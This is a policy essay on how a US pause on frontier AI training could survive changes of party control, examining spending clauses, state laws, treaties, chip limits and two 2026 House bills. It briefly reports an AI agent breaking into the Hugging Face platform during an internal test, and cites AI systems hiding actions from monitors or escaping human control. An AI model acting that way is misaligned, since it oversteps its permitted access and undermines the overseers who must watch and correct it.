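Whether a pause continues when nobody acts may matter more than who sits on the commission. In American politics, a single committee, chamber or president can stop a change. This helps a pause that stays in force until stated conditions are met, and it has helped California's 1976 halt on new nuclear plants last for fifty years. If officials have to renew a pause, any one of them can end it by refusing.

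Recent AI proposals from both parties have mostly used the weaker default. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, would have let its audit requirements expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses the stronger default, under which the ban stays until its conditions are met, though a hostile department could meet them with weak rules.

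Congress has gone further and tried to protect a default from later Congresses. The Affordable Care Act created a board whose proposals for cutting Medicare's costs would take effect unless Congress passed savings of its own. Under the law, Congress could abolish the board only through a resolution introduced by 1 February 2017 and passed by three-fifths of each chamber. No president ever nominated a member, so the board never did anything and had few defenders. Members of Congress introduced resolutions in time, but none passed, and in February 2018 Congress repealed the board in an ordinary budget law. The special clause had no effect, as Chief Justice Marshall's principle would suggest.

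A strong default can also keep a pause going after it has served its purpose. If lifting the pause requires scientific consensus, a few dissenters could prolong it for years. Sponsors who want the other party's voters to accept the pause have some reason to set achievable conditions for lifting it.

### Yearly spending clauses

Clauses in annual spending laws were able to halt offshore leasing and embryo research because the government sold the leases and paid for the research. Companies train AI models with private money, so Congress cannot stop them by withholding funds. But it could forbid officials to spend money on lifting a pause, such as by approving a training run or raising the compute threshold.

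Congress has used this method on guns. Federal law forbids people with felony convictions to own firearms but lets them apply for an exception. Since 1992 Congress has barred the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives from spending money on the applications, and for more than 32 years hardly anyone could get an exception, though the law still allowed them. In March 2025 Trump's Justice Department moved the job to another office, which the spending ban did not mention.

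To protect a pause, a clause in a spending law would have to cover every federal official. Congress would also have to renew the clause each year, though the temporary spending laws it often relies on normally carry old clauses forward. A determined majority could drop the clause, and the pause's supporters would then have to decide whether to shut down the government over it. Few would expect them to win after the 2025 shutdown, in which Democrats failed to save health subsidies for more than 20 million people.

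### State laws

A state law protects against a change of party in Washington because different voters choose the state's government on a different timetable. Democrats will hold 30 governorships in 2027, according to Lau and colleagues. State AI laws so far require safety plans and reports, and none halts training.

A state could probably ban sales of an AI model to its residents, though it could not stop a company from training the model elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. Losing California's customers would hurt an AI company but would not stop it from using the model internally to design the next one, which is one of the dangers a pause is meant to address.

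States could also pass laws that take effect only if the federal pause ends. Thirteen states had prepared abortion bans of this kind before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, and most of the bans took effect within weeks. A company that expected a reversal in January 2033 might then still be barred from selling its new model in New York or California, and that risk would lower the value of stockpiled chips.

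Congress can respond by preempting state law, which means forbidding states to regulate a subject. The president tried something similar without Congress in December 2025, when Executive Order 14365 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered onerous. States have continued to pass AI laws. Connecticut's governor signed a broad one in 2026 although CCIA, a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress writes a pause, it can protect the states' role by stating that the federal law is a floor, which lets stricter state laws stand. Companies would then lack the single set of rules that many of them want.

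### Treaties and physical limits

A president can withdraw from a treaty without the Senate, but Congress has tried to prevent this for NATO. A clause it passed in December 2023, sponsored by the Democrat Tim Kaine and the Republican Marco Rubio, forbids a president to leave the alliance without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has ruled on whether the clause is constitutional. A similar clause could protect an AI treaty, but the treaty's main safeguard would still be that 67 senators had voted for it, a number neither party has held alone since the 1960s.

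Restrictions on chips and data centres do little to stop a successor from changing the policy, but they limit what the change can achieve. A president can raise a compute threshold in a day, whereas a large data centre takes a year or more to build and a chip factory usually takes at least three.

At the growth rates assumed earlier, a pause from mid-2029 to January 2033 that also kept companies from adding chips would leave them nearly two years behind where they would have been without it, even if algorithms kept improving at full speed. A president who opposed the pause could not undo this delay by signing an order. Chip factories might make up part of the gap if they had kept their capacity by producing for other customers.

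Such a limit would have major drawbacks. It would affect every business that rents computing power, and the makers of chips, buildings and power equipment would join the AI companies in opposing it. Foreign companies would buy the chips that American companies could not, unless export controls also prevented that. Companies that expected the limit to end would still prepare sites and power lines.

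Less drastic physical measures would also have lasting effects. If Congress required every advanced chip to report its location, a president could stop anyone from reading the reports, but the chips already sold would keep the feature, and a later government could start reading the reports again.

### Two bills with sponsors from both parties

Support from both parties protects a policy in a way no clause can, because the people who might repeal it have already voted for it. Bipartisan support was the only explanation that fit all eight earlier moratoria. Two House bills from July 2026 show what such support currently achieves.

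The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. If a serious incident occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $20 million a day. Serious incidents would include a system hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism, or unintended behaviour that killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage.

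The shutdown power in Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill could be used only after an incident, and it would stop a system from running but would not stop a company from training the next one. The incident must also happen outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it.

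A hostile Secretary could do a lot to weaken the bill without Congress, because the bill tells the Secretary to update its definitions of covered companies and systems every year. The initial definition covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. Even if the Secretary left it alone, the minimum size of a covered training run would keep rising as computing gets cheaper. One supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu called the bill "the braking system that lets American AI accelerate", which may help explain why a Texas Republican could sponsor it.

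The second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would grant the stronger power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations after finding that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final order after 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

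A sympathetic Secretary could try to turn this into a pause. Holding back one model from July 2029 to the inauguration of January 2033 would take a provisional order followed by 14 consecutive final orders, each open to challenge in court and each based on a claim that disaster was imminent. A successor who disliked the result could end it by doing nothing, because the last order would lapse within 90 days of the inauguration.

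Two other clauses would make a later pause harder. One makes this procedure the only way for any official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Lieu, on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control directive that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline, after officials judged their safeguards too weak. He considers the directive a blunt instrument, but it stopped the models under existing powers and a Republican president. The FRONTIER Act would rule out a similar order on the same ground unless the Secretary followed the new procedure. A president who wanted a general pause by executive order would have to justify it by a danger that was not imminent.

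The other clause would let officials raise the compute threshold by rule but never lower it, so increasingly capable models would fall outside the Act as algorithms improved. The bill would delay any increase until at least 180 days after publication, which would slow a hostile successor slightly.

### The price of a Republican co-author

The FRONTIER Act had three sponsors from each party when it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The Republicans got preemption of state law, as the bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets of the preemption (*Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented a uniform national standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

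As introduced, the bill would have weakened the states as a backup while relying on a federal power that any Secretary may decline to use. Under a hostile administration, catastrophic risk might then go unregulated at both the state and federal levels.

Many Democrats disliked the June draft's three-year freeze on state laws. Lieu and two other leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said on the day of the draft's release that they could not support it. The trade union federation AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union also objected to the freeze, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The Republican leadership did not back the draft either. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, supported preemption but said he would look to the committee in charge, rather than to Obernolte, for a bill.

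After the election Trahan no longer needed Republican votes to pass a bill in the next House. On 19 November she published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. According to Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, it would also expand incident reporting and add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Each change would strengthen the law but also make it easier to describe as Democratic. Without his support, a bill would still need the votes of at least four Republican senators and probably Trump's signature.

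The parties' voters are closer together than this dispute suggests. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Members of Congress disagree mainly over who should regulate it, and a bargain on that question remains possible. A pause would leave less to bargain over, because a Republican who accepted one would have accepted what the party's leaders most object to.

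### Chip export controls

Limits on selling chips to China are the closest thing to an AI policy that both parties have adopted. Trump's first administration restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and extended the limits in 2020 to chips made abroad with American tools. Biden kept these restrictions and went much further in October 2022, when his Commerce Department barred China from buying the most advanced AI chips and the machines to make them. He tightened the rules again a year later. Both parties saw China as a rival, so the policy became stricter after the change of government in 2021.

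The party that started the controls also loosened them. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China even the H20, a chip designed to fall within the limits, but it reversed that decision in July. In December, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China, so less has changed in practice than the licences suggest.

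The strict controls on AI chips lasted a little over three years. Support from both parties protected them from a change of party control, but not from a president whom one company could persuade. Like Biden's chip diffusion rule, they rested on powers the executive could use at its discretion. Members of both parties are now trying to write limits into the annual defence bill, with support from Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries. If they succeed, a later president would need Congress's consent to loosen those limits.

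Export controls hurt one large American company, Nvidia, but helped many American AI companies by keeping chips from Chinese competitors. Under a pause, nearly every large AI company would have the same motive as Nvidia to oppose the policy.

### A weaker measure that lasts

The formula used earlier can compare a strong pause that may not survive with a weaker law that probably will. Suppose the next government has a 0.2 chance of wanting to end a law that both parties passed, instead of the 0.8 assumed for a one-party pause. With the other inputs unchanged, the weaker law survives each inauguration with probability 1 − (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.55) = 0.945. The table gives the average number of years each measure would stay in effect if it began in mid-2029.

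| Measure | Chance of surviving each inauguration | Expected years in effect by January 2037 (out of 7.5) | Expected years in effect by mid-2049 (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker law passed by both parties | 0.945 | 7.3 | 17.8 |
| One-party pause, by statute | 0.78 | 6.6 | 12.6 |
| One-party pause, by executive order | 0.60 | 5.9 | 8.8 |

If each year in effect counts equally, the weaker law would have to slow AI about 91 percent as much as a statutory pause to match it by 2037, and about 71 percent as much to match it by 2049. For a pause by executive order, the figures are 81 and 49 percent. The FRONTIER Act stops no training until an official makes a finding, so it falls far short of even the 49 percent. On this measure, strength matters more than durability, mainly because every policy enacted in 2029 would spend its first three and a half years under a government that supports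 it.

But some years of delay matter more than others. If companies could catch up completely, a pause that ended in 2033 would cause no lasting delay, and its early years would have been useful only for what people did during them. The weaker law might lead to more of this useful work. A register of developers, trained auditors and a legal power to suspend a model would already exist when a later government wanted them, whereas building them during a pause would take up some of its limited time.

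A weak law can also become stronger over time. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required countries only to halve their use of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed on a complete phase-out three years later, after the evidence had worsened and manufacturers had found substitutes. By contrast, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency so little power that a court overturned most of its asbestos ban in 1991, and Congress did not repair the law until 2016. AI has no equivalent of the substitute chemicals, so a weak AI law would more likely go unrepaired for decades, as the 1976 act did, unless there is an accident.

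Supporters of a pause can sometimes combine bipartisan and party-line laws. They could pass a register and a reporting duty with Republican votes and add a halt later by themselves, so that ending the halt would not also end the register. The order matters, because Republicans would have little reason to help build the systems for a pause they expected to follow. If the first law made an emergency procedure the only way to impose a halt, the later law would have to override that clause expressly.

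### Whether a party may protect a pause from later voters

If a party campaigned in 2032 on ending the pause and won the presidency and both chambers, but a commission it could not replace kept the pause in force, many of its voters would reasonably feel cheated. The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* made the related, more general argument that officials must be removable so that they stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people".

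In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that no generation had the right to bind the next, and that every law should therefore expire after 19 years. Madison answered that some public works and debts benefit people not yet born, and that nobody could plan if all laws kept lapsing. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in 2002 that legislatures should be free to bind their successors, since they already do so in effect when they borrow money or confirm judges for life.

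Supporters of a pause can also argue that protecting it would protect later voters' choices. If a lapse let a company build a system that escaped human control, those voters would lose the power to decide anything about it, whereas under a pause they could resume development whenever they chose. This is persuasive to the extent that the danger is real, which the two parties would be disputing. People who think the danger is small will point out that a pause also permanently takes the choice away from patients who die for lack of a better medicine.

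The sponsors might also object to the device if their opponents used it. In 2025 House Republicans voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Under the same device, a commission could have kept that ban in force after 2028, with one Republican member able to prevent its repeal. A Democrat who would have objected to that has some reason to hesitate before proposing the same arrangement for a pause.

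This objection applies more to some devices than to others. A rule that a new government must publish its reasons, answer the earlier evidence and wait 180 days delays the voters' decision without blocking it. State laws leave each state's voters in charge, and a new government can end a limit on chips, though it cannot recover the lost time. A commission that needs a minority member's vote to lift the pause can block the voters' decision for as long as that member's seat stays empty. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the minority vote only for the first six years, after which an ordinary majority could lift the pause. If the pause began in mid-2029, voters would by then have chosen three new Congresses and at least one president.
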